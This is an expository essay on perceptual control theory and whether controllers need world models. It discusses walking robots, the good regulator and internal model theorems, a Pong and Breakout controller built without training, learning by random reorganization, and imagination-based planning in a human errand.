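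Barter and Yin tested the robot on piled rocks (19 sessions, 46 targets) and on loose rocks (18 sessions, 54 targets). They report that it reliably reached sequences of targets on such ground. While the robot stepped in place, they turned off the loop that controls pitch, and its trunk drifted out of position. Turning the loop on again brought the trunk back, so the steps were disturbing the trunk and feedback was correcting the effects. The robot is slow, at about 8 centimeters per second, which Barter and Yin attribute mainly to cheap motors.

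They go further and claim that the robot has no internal model of its body and doesn't compute forward kinematics, the calculation of a body part's position from the joint angles. This is hard to reconcile with their own description, in which the robot calculates the positions of its parts by trigonometry from joint angles and known segment lengths. That is forward kinematics in the usual sense. The robot also varies the strength of its corrections with its posture, because the same joint movement raises a crouching body by a different amount than a body on tiptoe. It does avoid calculating a whole set of joint angles in advance.

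Their criticism that policies learned by trial and error cope poorly with new surroundings and disturbances also looks weak now. By 2020, other researchers had already trained a four-legged robot in simulation and sent it across mud, snow and rubble that it had not met in training. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats world models and trained whole-body control as main methods of robotics. Feedback without training can get a robot across rocks, but trained controllers can also handle rough ground.

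### Is there a model in a thermostat?

Kennaway used the word "model" fairly strictly when he denied that Archy has one. In later online essays and discussions about thermostats and cruise controls, he explained that a model consists of signals that relate to one another as the corresponding things in the world do, and that it can be used to predict how those things will behave. A thermostat instead has a rule for turning the heater on below one temperature and off above another, and the rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

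The engineer who designs the thermostat has a model, perhaps of how fast the room loses heat. He argued that the thermostat itself does not contain this model. Once it is installed, its behavior depends only on what the engineer built into it, not on the engineer's reasoning. The same holds for a controller that evolved. He agreed that some controllers do contain models, such as a Smith predictor, which simulates the process it controls to make up for a delay.

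The staircase illustrates Kennaway's argument. He understood the geometry that prevented the robot from climbing with a level body, and he changed the variable that the loops control. The new version climbs stairs without a model of that geometry.

His critics replied that a working controller must match its world in some way, and that a designer or evolution has to produce the match. In information theory, two things share information if knowing one makes the other easier to describe. A thermostat's sensor shares information with the room in this sense, and so do a controller's settings.

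The loop from the first section shows how much. It had a gain of 99 and moved its output one hundredth of the way toward the computed value at each step. Suppose that one unit of output moves the perception by b units, where b was 1 in the original example. The loop is stable only if

(1 + 99b) / 100 < 2

so b must be less than about 2.01. Someone who finds this loop working well can infer that its output pushes the perception in the right direction and that b is below about 2. That is real information about the world, but it is only a rough range. The loop itself never uses it to predict anything.

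Successful controllers do carry information, as the critics said, but he was right that this doesn't amount to a working simulation. Tracking alone doesn't explain control because, as he pointed out, a thermometer tracks the temperature as well as a thermostat does but controls nothing.

You can't predict an action's effects from the thermostat's switching rule, so the rule isn't a world model in the sense used here. Archy is a borderline case. Its table of ones, zeros and minus ones records which way each joint should turn to correct each body error, so you could use it to predict roughly how the body would move. The table resembles the two-joint arm's Jacobian with only the signs kept. Archy therefore has at most a very crude model of its own body, and it has no model of the stairs.

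### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the title of Conant and Ashby (1970), is a famous slogan in cybernetics and directly contradicts Kennaway. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

Their proof assumes that events in the regulated system occur with fixed probabilities, and that the event and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. A regulator is best if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread.

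Suppose cold and hot days are equally common. Heating on a cold day or cooling on a hot day makes a room comfortable, and doing the opposite makes it uncomfortable. A regulator that chooses by coin toss makes the room comfortable half the time, so the entropy of the outcome is one bit. A regulator that always heats on cold days and cools on hot days reduces the entropy to zero.

The proof is by contradiction. If a best regulator sometimes responded to the same event with actions that led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction made the outcomes less evenly spread, would lower the entropy. The regulator would then not be the best. All of its actions in response to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. The simplest best regulator is then a rule that assigns one action to each event.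 Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

Most critics accept the mathematics but not the name. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay, calls the main theorem correct but trivial. A rule such as "if it is cold, heat" predicts nothing. If one action gave the same outcome every day, the simplest best regulator could perform it regardless of the weather, and that regulator would still count as a model under the theorem. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a regulator that cools on cold days and heats on hot days makes the room uncomfortable every time, and that constant outcome has zero entropy.

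The title also overstates what the proof shows. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider these needlessly complex.

The theorem has little bearing on the robots. Conant and Ashby mainly had in mind regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance and act before any error appears. In their example, a cow enters a stream of icy air and its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has sensed the cold. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because such a regulator can't act until some error appears. Archy regulates by error, and its height varies slightly with the load. If a regulator that sensed the load directly could remove this variation, Archy would not be a best regulator, and the theorem would not apply to it.

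In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth tries to rescue the idea by adding an information bottleneck: the regulator must compress what it has observed before it learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the best compressed record must contain the probabilities of the system's possible states, which is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. Archy has no such bottleneck, because its standing loops can respond to current errors without keeping a record for unknown future tasks.

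*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition. In its setup, an agent and its environment change in discrete steps without randomness, and an observer picks a set of acceptable joint states. The agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting points, the agent and environment stay within that set forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can then assign each internal state of the agent a "belief" about the environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings come in.

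For a thermostat, the state "heater on" might stand for the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees. Virgo and colleagues emphasize that the observer supplies part of this interpretation and that the resulting model may be trivial. The theorem therefore applies to even very simple controllers, but it doesn't show that they contain anything Kennaway would have called a model.

### The internal model principle

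In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more precise result from control engineering, the internal model principle. It assumes that the system is linear, meaning that effects add up and are proportional to their causes. It also assumes that the disturbances and reference values, such as a constant push or a regular wave, come from a known type of linear process. For the error to shrink to zero, and to keep doing so even if the properties of the controlled system change slightly, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances and reference values.

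The simplest case is a steady push. A constant disturbance d satisfies

rate of change of d = 0

An integrator, which accumulates error, satisfies

rate of change of output = K × error

When the error is zero, the integrator's output stays constant, as the push does. Both obey the same equation, so the integrator is the copy that the principle requires. With a reference value of 20 and a disturbance of 10, the output rises to 10 and stays there with no error left.

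A controller needs two integrators in series to cancel a steadily growing disturbance completely, and an oscillator with the same period to cancel a rhythmic one. The cursor in the tracking example stayed 20 pixels behind a steadily climbing target because the loop had only one of the two integrators it needed.

Archy works without the copy because it does not remove errors completely. Suppose its height loop sets a joint speed of 10 for each unit of height error, and the joint loop produces a torque of 100 for each unit of speed error. If the leg isn't moving and the load requires a torque of 50, the height error must be 50/1,000, or 0.05. High gains make the error too small to notice, but it remains as long as the load does. If the user switches on the integral term and removes its leak, the error disappears, and the controller contains the copy.

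The copy is a very modest kind of model. It describes how a push changes over time, not the stairs or the robot's body, and for a steady push it amounts to one stored number. The principle therefore doesn't refute Kennaway's claim about Archy's default version. It does show that a controller can't eliminate error without a model, at least in a linear system that has to remain accurate when its properties change.

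### Agents that can pursue many goals

A robot that only has to stay upright may need very little knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what changes when an agent can pursue many different goals. They were responding partly to Brooks's proposal that intelligent behavior can do without internal representations because the world is its own best model.

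The agent is in a world with a finite number of states. It sees the current state completely and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is given a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and its history.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Such goals can form a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", whose depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives, so that the agent succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer.

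An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

its chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

The number δ is the allowed shortfall. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, a competent agent has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The definition places no requirements on how the agent gets its results.

Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover the world's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70 percent of the time. The agent must push the door ten times, returning to the same starting state after each attempt. It must also pick one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times, and it succeeds if the outcome it picked happens. The agent can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can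 do is pick the likelier outcome, and its actions show which one it picked.

The experimenter repeats the question with larger and larger values of r. When r is 6, the door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times, so the best agent pursues that alternative. When r is 7, the door has a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent switches. A switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.7, though any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the world's dynamics.

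For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, this is 0.23 for a depth of 10, 0.07 for a depth of 100 and 0.02 for a depth of 1,000. An agent that can handle long sequences of subgoals must therefore reflect the world's probabilities quite accurately, even if it often fails.

The researchers also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

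Richens and colleagues prove, however, that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals, those it must achieve at the very next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Given two doors, it would choose the same one whether their chances of opening were 70 and 60 percent or 7 and 6 percent.

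The walking robots fit neither theorem, though the description above may sound like a feedback loop, which acts on its current error. Archy's landmark is many steps away, so reaching it is not an immediate goal, but it is a single goal, and the formula gives no useful limit when n is 1. Barter and Yin's robot visited three targets in a row, but the experimenter supplied the sequence, and the robot could not receive an instruction such as "either reach the first target or visit the other two". The robots also operate in a continuous world that they sense only partly, while the theorem assumes a finite one that the agent sees completely.

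The theorem therefore allows capable machines to lack world models if their goals are narrow or someone else puts those goals in order. But if a machine meets the theorem's conditions and handles long, varied goals, its behavior must reflect how the world works, so Brooks's proposal seems to be wrong for such machines.

### Having a model and searching with one

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses the model for any particular purpose, so even for these machines it doesn't establish planning. The experimenter assembles the model by asking many questions, and could recover the same probabilities from an enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal. A machine using that table would compare nothing when it acted, although whoever filled in the table might have searched for a long time to find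 the right actions.

A controller can also use a model continuously without searching. A Smith predictor makes one prediction and one correction, and never compares simulated actions. The simulated fielder who predicts the landing point and runs toward it works in much the same way. But the fielder who turned her back on the ball was searching, because her program compared possible runs before each movement.

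Search doesn't always need a world model, either. Someone with an unfamiliar bunch of keys can try them in the lock one by one until one turns. She doesn't need to predict which key will work because she can see the result of each attempt, but this method works only if a wrong key does no harm. With a model, she could rule out some keys without trying them, which matters most when a mistake is permanent.

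Evidence that a system contains a model does not show that the system plans. To show that it searches, researchers would have to find the candidate actions inside the system and show that changing how the system evaluates them changes what it does.

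## Playing Pong and Breakout without training, and how loops are learned

We can tell whether a hand-written controller compares alternatives by reading its program, without having to guess from its behavior. Tauseef Gulrez and Warren Mansell wrote such a controller for two Atari video games and described it in the preprint *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (2021). In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and loses a life whenever the ball gets past. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return the ball to an opponent, and the first side to reach 21 points wins.

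The controller plays both games with the same four loops and without training. Gulrez and Mansell report that it matches or beats neural networks trained on millions of frames, although the two researchers had already solved much of the problem themselves before the first game.

### Four loops and one distance

The top loop perceives the distance between paddle and ball, and its reference value is zero. Its error sets the reference value for the paddle's direction of movement. The error in direction sets the reference value for the paddle's position, and the error in position sets the reference value for pressing the left or right button. The error in this last loop determines how often the program presses the button. A counter tracks the presses and resets whenever it reaches three.

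Every gain is 1. In the journal version, *High Performance on Atari Games Using Perceptual Control Architecture Without Training*, Gulrez and Mansell (2022) explain that this required no assumptions about the best values. But the effect of a gain of 1 depends on the units of the error. If the ball is 32 pixels away on a screen 160 pixels wide, the error is 32 in pixels and 0.2 in screen widths. A gain of 1 with pixels has the same effect as a gain of 160 with screen widths, so choosing the units also means choosing the gain.

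With every gain at 1, the four subtractions also collapse into a single sum:

final error = −(distance + direction + position + button press)

Distance here is the paddle's position minus the ball's. A program with this one formula would press the same buttons, much as one formula could replace most of the balancing robot's four loops. The scores therefore can't show that four levels work better than one, and Gulrez and Mansell don't report a version with fewer levels.

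The controller follows the ball the whole time instead of predicting where it will come down. This works as long as the paddle can keep up. The controller also doesn't perceive the bricks. When only one or two were left, the game often got stuck, so the researchers added random noise to the controller, which usually made it lose a life. A person might aim by catching the ball on the paddle's edge, but that means accepting a gap between the ball and the middle of the paddle, which counts as an error in the top loop. A higher loop could change the reference value for that gap from zero to a few pixels, but the system would still need a way to find out which offset sends the ball toward the last brick.

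### Comparing the scores

The controller's best Breakout score in 500 complete games was 862. The game's maximum is 864, which is also the human record. The preprint reports an "average highest score of 400+" and the journal version reports "800+", but it is unclear which scores were averaged.

The preprint reports a best Pong score of 18 with frame skipping and 21 without. Frame skipping repeats each action for several frames before the player sees a new picture, so the loops act on older information. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so 21 means the opponent never scored. The journal version states that the controller can win by five or six points, which suggests that 21 was unusual.

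The journal version also added a third game, Video Pinball, and compared the controller with trained agents under the heading "Best Score". These are some of the figures.

| Player | Breakout | Pong | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 418.5 | 21 | 42,684 |
| A3C (2016) | 551.6 | 11.4 | 331,628.1 |
| IQN (2018) | 734 | 21 | 698,045 |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | 312 | 20 | 41,860 |
| Perceptual controller | 862 | 21 | 203,261 |
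| Random play | 2 | −20 | 16,256.9 |

Breakout awards whole points, so the scores of 418.5 and 551.6 must be averages, and the table compares them with the best of the controller's 500 games. The rival scores also changed between versions. IQN's Breakout score was 79 in the preprint and 734 in the journal version, a ninefold difference that suggests the figures come from tests under different conditions. In Video Pinball, two of the four trained agents shown here did better than the controller, although Gulrez and Mansell claim it performs at least as well as trained agents. They explain that rattling the levers very fast may score more but isn't how people play.

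The table leaves out the strongest rival, MuZero, an agent that plans with a world model it has learned. The article mentions MuZero but doesn't list its scores. MuZero had reached the full 864 points in Breakout by 2020, and in the same year an agent called Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. Some of the table's scores were therefore out of date when the article appeared, and Atari has long since stopped being a serious test of the best systems. In 2021, an agent called EfficientZero passed the median human score on a smaller set of games after about two hours of play, so trained agents no longer always need weeks of practice.

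The trained agents also had a harder task, because they received the screen's pixels and the score and had to discover what mattered. Gulrez and Mansell gave their controller the distance between ball and paddle, which they measured by finding the outlines of both with a standard image-processing function. Both games happen to reward a player for keeping this distance small.

Many games don't have such a convenient variable. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player has to take a roundabout route to a key, and loses a life if they fall from a ledge. A loop that only reduced the distance to the key could walk the player off the ledge. The researchers acknowledge in the journal version that they have not looked at problems in which rewards are rare.

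Still, the comparison with human beginners is reasonable. Gulrez and Mansell point out that people need little practice at a new game once they have accurate instructions, and "keep the paddle under the ball" is a good instruction for Breakout. Their controller shows that a simple system can follow it. Finding the instruction is harder. They argue that systematically analyzing the sensors, effectors and task can produce such a design, and cite earlier work that turned this kind of analysis into an algorithm. An animal has no engineer to do this for it, so Powers needed a process that could build loops without any prior information about the task.

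### How a bacterium finds food

Powers called this process reorganization. He took the idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and included it in the 1960 article. When a variable essential to life, such as blood glucose, stays away from its inherited reference value, the brain's connections begin to change at random. The changes stop when the error is gone, and the brain keeps the organization it has at that moment.

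Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, calls the concept of reorganization irrefutable, since random changes that continue until an error disappears can only end in success. But the animal may die before the error disappears. For 20 years, Powers couldn't see how random changes could be efficient enough, and he admits that supporters of the theory assumed they were. He compares this to the way people once used natural selection to rescue any part of evolutionary theory that was in trouble.

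He found a solution in a 1980 book by Daniel Koshland about how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line by spinning seven or eight long, thin filaments called flagella. Occasionally some of them reverse and the bacterium tumbles. It then swims off in a new direction unrelated to where the food is.

The bacterium controls only the timing of its tumbles. According to Harvard MCB's *More Tricks in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, it compares the concentrations of chemicals over the past second with those a few seconds earlier. The bacterium tends to keep going if an attractive chemical is becoming more concentrated, and otherwise it soon tumbles.

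Suppose each tumble left it facing either toward the food or away from it, with equal chances, and it then swam for two seconds if it faced the food but one second if it faced away. On average, two runs would take three seconds and bring it one second's swim closer. Although it never chose a direction, it would approach the food at a third of its swimming speed.

People can steer in the same way. In a computer demonstration from *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003), the user can change a moving dot's direction only by tapping the space bar, and each tap sets a new direction at random. Users always get the dot to its target, on average at least half as fast as if they could steer it directly.

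*Selection of Consequences* (Marken, 2014) uses a similar task to argue against reinforcement, the idea that a good result makes the preceding action more likely. A tap is as likely to have a bad result as a good one, so a program in which good results strengthen tapping wanders aimlessly. A person taps only when the dot is going the wrong way.

This counts against the simplest version of reinforcement, in which the learner ignores its situation. A learner that can perceive whether the dot is approaching the target could learn to tap only when it isn't, because that is when tapping helps. In *Learning to Navigate in Chemical Fields Without A Map* (2025), a simulated swimmer controlled by a reinforcement-learning agent did something similar, keeping a nearly constant course while the concentration rose and turning sharply when the concentration fell. Unlike *E. coli*, it also steered gradually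 during its runs.

### Applying the same rule to a loop

In 1989, Marken and Powers built a model of this kind of steering. Marken reprints their article, subtitled "Trial and Error as a Control Process", in *Mind Readings*. Mansell and Huddy (2020), in *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, describe the model as following a principle similar to the one people used when they could control only the timing of a random change.

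To turn this into a theory of learning, one replaces the bacterium's position with the values of a loop's parameters. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change every parameter by a small amount.
2. Let the loop run for a while and measure its average error.
3. If the error has fallen, make the same changes again next time. If it has risen, draw new changes at random.

For example, suppose that a loop controls one joint of an arm, but its output also reaches the neighboring joint. For each unit of error, its first correction turns its own joint by a units and the neighbor by b. The best values are a = 1 and b = 0, because the correction then removes the whole error and leaves the neighbor alone. With other values, an error of 1 − a remains at the loop's own joint, and the neighboring joint is off by b. We can combine the two into

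total error = √[(1 − a)² + b²]

The run below starts with a at 0.4 and b at 0.6. I rounded only the total error, and the random changes are all the same size.

| Trial | Change in a and b | a | b | Total error | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 | draw a change |
| 1 | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | draw a new change |
| 2 | +0.2, −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.76 | repeat |
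| 3 | +0.2, −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.61 | repeat |
| 4 | +0.2, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | repeat |
| 5 | +0.2, −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | repeat |
| 6 | +0.2, −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | draw a new change |
| 7 | −0.2, −0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | repeat |
| 8 | −0.2, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | repeat |
| 9 | −0.2, −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.10 | repeat |
| 10 | −0.2, −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.32 | draw a new change |

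The draws in this example are fairly lucky, but about half of all directions reduce the error when the current values are far from the best ones. The algorithm doesn't return to earlier values after a bad trial, just as a bacterium doesn't swim back. With changes of a fixed size, it would keep wandering around the best values. It can settle if the changes shrink as the error does, an option that Mansell and Huddy describe.

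Completely random jumps would take much longer. If each trial drew a between 0 and 2 and b between −1 and 1, reaching a total error of 0.1 or less would take about 127 draws on average. Powers reports that the bacterium's method was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps in one two-dimensional model, and that the advantage grows quickly with more variables.

### An arm that tunes itself

The most elaborate demonstration is the self-tuning arm in Powers's 2008 book. It has 14 control systems, one for each joint angle. At first, every system's output affects all 14 joints, so the systems disturb one another. Reorganization adjusts the 196 weights on these connections, 182 of which link a system to a joint other than its own. By the end, most of these cross-connections have disappeared, and each system controls its own joint without interfering with the rest. The arm can then smoothly perform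 a movement from Tai Chi.

Powers tried two versions. In the global one, a single measure of error for the whole arm determines when all 196 weights get new random rates of change. In the local one, each system changes only its own 14 weights, depending on whether its own error is rising. Both worked, and the local version was slightly faster. Powers preferred it because nothing has to direct reorganization to the right place. A system with a lasting error changes itself, and if that fails, the error disturbs the systems above it, which then begin to change too.

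The arm learned only how to act, because Powers had already decided which joint angle each system would perceive, just as Gulrez and Mansell decided that their controller would perceive the distance to the ball. Powers acknowledged that the method must depend on certain properties of the environment and that nobody yet knew which ones. As Mansell and Huddy point out, he did not try to compare the arm's learning quantitatively with that of a real animal or person.

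Later simulations have applied reorganization to stacked loops. Mansell and Huddy describe one with 20 simulated agents, each with three levels. Two middle loops competed to set the reference value of the same bottom loop, and a top loop set the reference values of the middle ones. The connections between levels started with random strengths. Agents that could reorganize regained more control than those that could not, and they did best when only the top level changed. This supports the idea that it matters where in a hierarchy the random changes occur. But the simulation's designers had fixed the number of levels and the perceptions in advance, so the agents learned only the strengths of the connections.

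A doctoral thesis by Hawker (2021) automates more of the design by formalizing a process that generates control hierarchies and optimizes them hierarchically. Working through the levels in order could save many trials. With four levels and ten possible gains for each, testing every combination would take 10,000 trials, but 40 would be enough if each level can be settled before the next is added. Gulrez and Mansell suggest that reorganization could also tune their game controller's gains and choose its inputs, but they did not try this.

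### Random changes and gradient descent

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the two-joint example, the slope of the squared error is −2(1 − a) for a and 2b for b. At the start, these are −1.2 and 1.2. Subtracting half of each slope from its parameter changes a from 0.4 to 1 and b from 0.6 to 0, so one step reaches the best values. Training is rarely this easy, but the example shows how much a learner can gain from having the slopes.

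The random method needs only a single number that measures whether performance is improving. In the early 1990s, Anderson argued in *Biased Random-Walk Learning* that this makes it more plausible as a theory of the brain. A signal broadcast to many synapses can convey overall success or failure, but it is hard to see how each synapse could learn how much it contributed. He and Hans Bremermann used the method to train small networks on problems that simpler learning rules had failed to solve. It was usually slower than gradient descent, but the trained networks compared well. In an idealized three-dimensional case, its path was on average only 39 percent longer than the direct one.

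The disadvantage grows with the number of parameters, because more and more directions make hardly any difference. With two parameters, a random direction has on average about 64 percent of the slope of the best direction. With 50, it has about 11 percent, and with a million, less than 0.1 percent. Powers likewise found the method respectably fast for systems of up to 50 variables but slower as the number increased. Random changes can still train large networks, given enough computing power. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained networks to play Atari games by testing many randomly altered copies in parallel and combining the results, which gives a rough estimate of the slope.

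### Searching before the act

Reorganization fits most of the definition of search, but its candidates are controllers instead of actions or plans. It changes a controller, evaluates the result by letting it run, and either continues in the same direction or tries another direction. Cziko, in *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, describes it as blind variation and selection in the service of a goal. His example is a teenager who learned to drive in summer and encounters snow for the first time. The driver needs a new reference value for his speed around corners, and since he doesn't know what speed is safe, he has to find it partly by trial and error. Once he finds it, his loops can hold that speed without comparing it with others.

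Like Demski's gambler, the driver bears the consequences of every trial. He can't test a speed without driving at it, and one bad trial may put him in a ditch. A bacterium that swims the wrong way for a second loses very little. Reorganization therefore works best where mistakes do little harm, and it can't by itself teach an animal to avoid an error that kills it on the first attempt. Evolution can instill that avoidance, because other animals have already made the error. A robot can learn it in a simulator, where it can fall thousands of times without damage.

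Gradient descent is a search only in a looser sense, since it calculates a direction instead of trying several. But in reinforcement learning, the agent also tries actions and uses their results to adjust the network. Either way, the policy takes shape mostly before the game whose result appears in the table.

Trained Atari agents differ in how much they compare alternatives during play. DQN's network estimates the points to come after each possible button press, and the agent chooses the press with the highest estimate. This comparison is very small and doesn't involve simulating what would follow. MuZero uses its world model to explore many possible continuations before each move. The perceptual controller doesn't compare button presses or simulate continuations, because its errors lead directly to a button press.

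"Without search" therefore accurately describes how the perceptual controller plays, but not how it was made. Gulrez and Mansell did the searching when they worked out which distance to control and how to connect it to the buttons. In an animal, evolution and reorganization would have to make those choices. The finished loop works for as long as that distance is the right variable to control. It no longer is when only the last bricks in Breakout remain, but the loop still keeps the paddle under the ball.

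## Human errands, imagined actions and conflicting goals

Unlike the Breakout controller, people often notice when their usual method has stopped working. Suppose a woman has promised to collect medicine for a sick neighbor from a pharmacy across the river. It is 5:48, and the pharmacy closes at 6:00. When she reaches the bridge, a barrier blocks the road.

### From a promise to the pedals

The upper levels of Powers's hierarchy are supposed to cover errands like this one. *The Take Control Course* (Morris, Mansell and McEvoy, 2016) gives "being a good person" as an example of a system concept, the highest level. In the woman's case, the loop for that concept sets the reference value for a principle, keeping promises. The principle loop selects a program, which is to collect the medicine if it is ready and wait if it isn't. The program calls for a sequence of places, namely the high street,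 the bridge and the pharmacy's parking lot. Each place in turn supplies reference values for the loops that control her lane, her speed and finally the tension in her muscles.

*Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about Powers's 1973 book, gives an example from the middle of such a stack. A driver who knows that his brakes work badly on ice keeps a longer distance than usual from the car ahead. A loop that controls the risk of an accident has raised the reference value for distance, and the distance loop then works as it always does.

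At the barrier, the woman's lower loops work normally and she brakes. But the sequence loop's error persists because she can't cross the bridge. The promise is now at risk too, so the principle loop may select another program, such as phoning the pharmacy to ask if someone can stay late. This is a stronger example of varying the means to an end than pressing harder on a pedal, because the new action shares only its purpose with the old one.

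If she has met this barrier before, the program may already have a branch for it. Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* gives the example "If the bridge is broken then we will take the detour." Perceiving that the bridge is closed selects a different sequence, so she doesn't have to compare routes. She could also follow detour signs, driving from each one to the next. In both cases she moves away from the pharmacy to reach it, and an onlooker might wrongly think she had planned the route.

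Now suppose there are no signs, she has never had to take another route, and she has 12 minutes. One bridge is 3 kilometers to the south, through evening traffic moving at 12 kilometers per hour, so that route would take 15 minutes. The other route is 8 kilometers on a ring road to the north, which takes 8 minutes at 60 kilometers per hour. The ring road has no exit before the bridge.

She can't choose between these routes by feedback alone. She is on the wrong side of the river and short of time, but these errors are the same whichever way she turns, and both routes first take her farther from the pharmacy. If she tried the southern route, spent five minutes in traffic and five more driving back, she would have two minutes left for an eight-minute drive.

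### The imagination connection

Powers answered that people can try out actions in their imagination. In his 1973 book, he proposed that reference values are recordings of past perceptions, which a higher loop retrieves from memory. Moore describes two switches in this design. One determines whether the recording goes down to the lower loop as a reference value, and the other determines what the higher levels receive as their perception. Together, the switches give four modes.

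| Mode | Recording acts as a reference value | What the higher levels receive |
|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | the current perception |
| Passive observation | no | the current perception |
| Automatic | yes | nothing |
| Imagination | no | the recording itself |

Someone who drives home along a familiar road and remembers nothing of the trip may have been in automatic mode. In imagination mode, the higher loop receives the perception it specified, as though the lower loop had already produced it perfectly. The woman can sit at the barrier and, without turning the wheel, call up the perception of being on the ring road.

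In this simplest form, however, imagination always succeeds, because the perceptual signal equals the reference value r whatever the disturbance. The woman could imagine driving across the closed bridge as easily as along the ring road, and in her imagination both routes would get her to the pharmacy on time if that was her goal. To tell which route would work, she needs information about what would really happen on each.

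The recordings may supply part of it. If she has driven south at this hour before, her memory of the trip includes the traffic. According to Taylor, Powers's connection lets people imagine only the kinds of perception they have already developed, though they can combine these in new ways. A person can use a memory of an action's results to predict the results of repeating it, so even a stock of recordings is a simple world model in the sense used here.

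Taylor also draws a version with an explicit world model inside the loop. The loop's output goes into the model, which returns the perception that the output would probably produce. Taylor points out that a person can try plans much faster in imagination than in the world, and that imagining a bad plan does no permanent damage to the situation in which a good one might have worked.

Suppose the woman controls the number of minutes by which she is late, with a reference value of zero. She imagines the southern route, which takes 15 minutes when she has 12, and the model returns a lateness of 3. She imagines the northern one, and the model returns 0. She turns north. In Moore's extension of the theory, this becomes a general rule, which in simplified form is

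chosen action = the action for which |r − predicted p| is smallest

Moore identifies this calculation with planning and with Powers's imagination mode. He argues that agents need it when they can't observe the consequences of their actions in time, or when always moving toward the goal would leave them stuck. The closed bridge is an example of both.

Moore applies the word "search" to all negative feedback, which is broader than its use here. The broader usage blurs the difference between correcting an error and comparing two routes, which is the difference that matters at the barrier.

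### Planning with reference values

The imagination connection therefore brings world models back into the theory, and it also brings back search when a person imagines more than one route and compares them. A person who imagines a single route and then takes it has made a prediction but no comparison. Powers's circuit does not specify what proposes the routes, when the woman should stop imagining, or what switches her back to control. A simple rule might be enough, such as imagining one route after another until the predicted lateness reaches zero. But this rule is already a small planner that someone has to add to the loops.

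The form of the plan is still distinctive. Taylor describes planning as controlling the program level in imagination. At this level, if-then choices select reference values for lower loops. The woman decides to take the ring road without deciding how to turn the wheel, because the lower loops will adjust for the wind and the other cars when she meets them.

This division of labor makes the search far smaller. If she chose between turning the wheel left, turning it right and holding it still ten times a second for ten minutes, she would have 3 to the power of 6,000 possible sequences. If she only chooses among three exits at each of five junctions, she has 243. Many planners outside the theory use the same two layers, so the arrangement is sensible but not evidence for Powers's hierarchy in particular.

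In a 1993 message that Taylor reprints, Powers himself gave an example of the knowledge that planning needs. Someone who wants to drive from Durango to Denver will arrive only by staying on the roads. He called such a fact a contingency, a link between actions and consequences that the environment imposes. A loop that only reduced the distance to Denver would have no place to store that fact.

Stored knowledge also goes out of date. Taylor's example is a pencil in a desk drawer, which is probably still there if you saw it yesterday but may well be gone if you saw it last year. The northern bridge may have closed since the woman last used it, in which case she will fail to complete the errand because she took the ring road. Her plan can include branches for the disturbances she foresees, but it may still fail even if it worked when she imagined it.

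Search may also disappear with practice. If the bridge is often closed, Taylor expects reorganization to build the distinction between open and closed bridges into the hierarchy. The woman would then turn north without imagining anything. Someone watching her car could not tell whether she had searched. To find out, they would have to introduce something that only an imagined comparison would take into account, such as a radio report of an accident on the ring road, and see whether she responded to it the first time.

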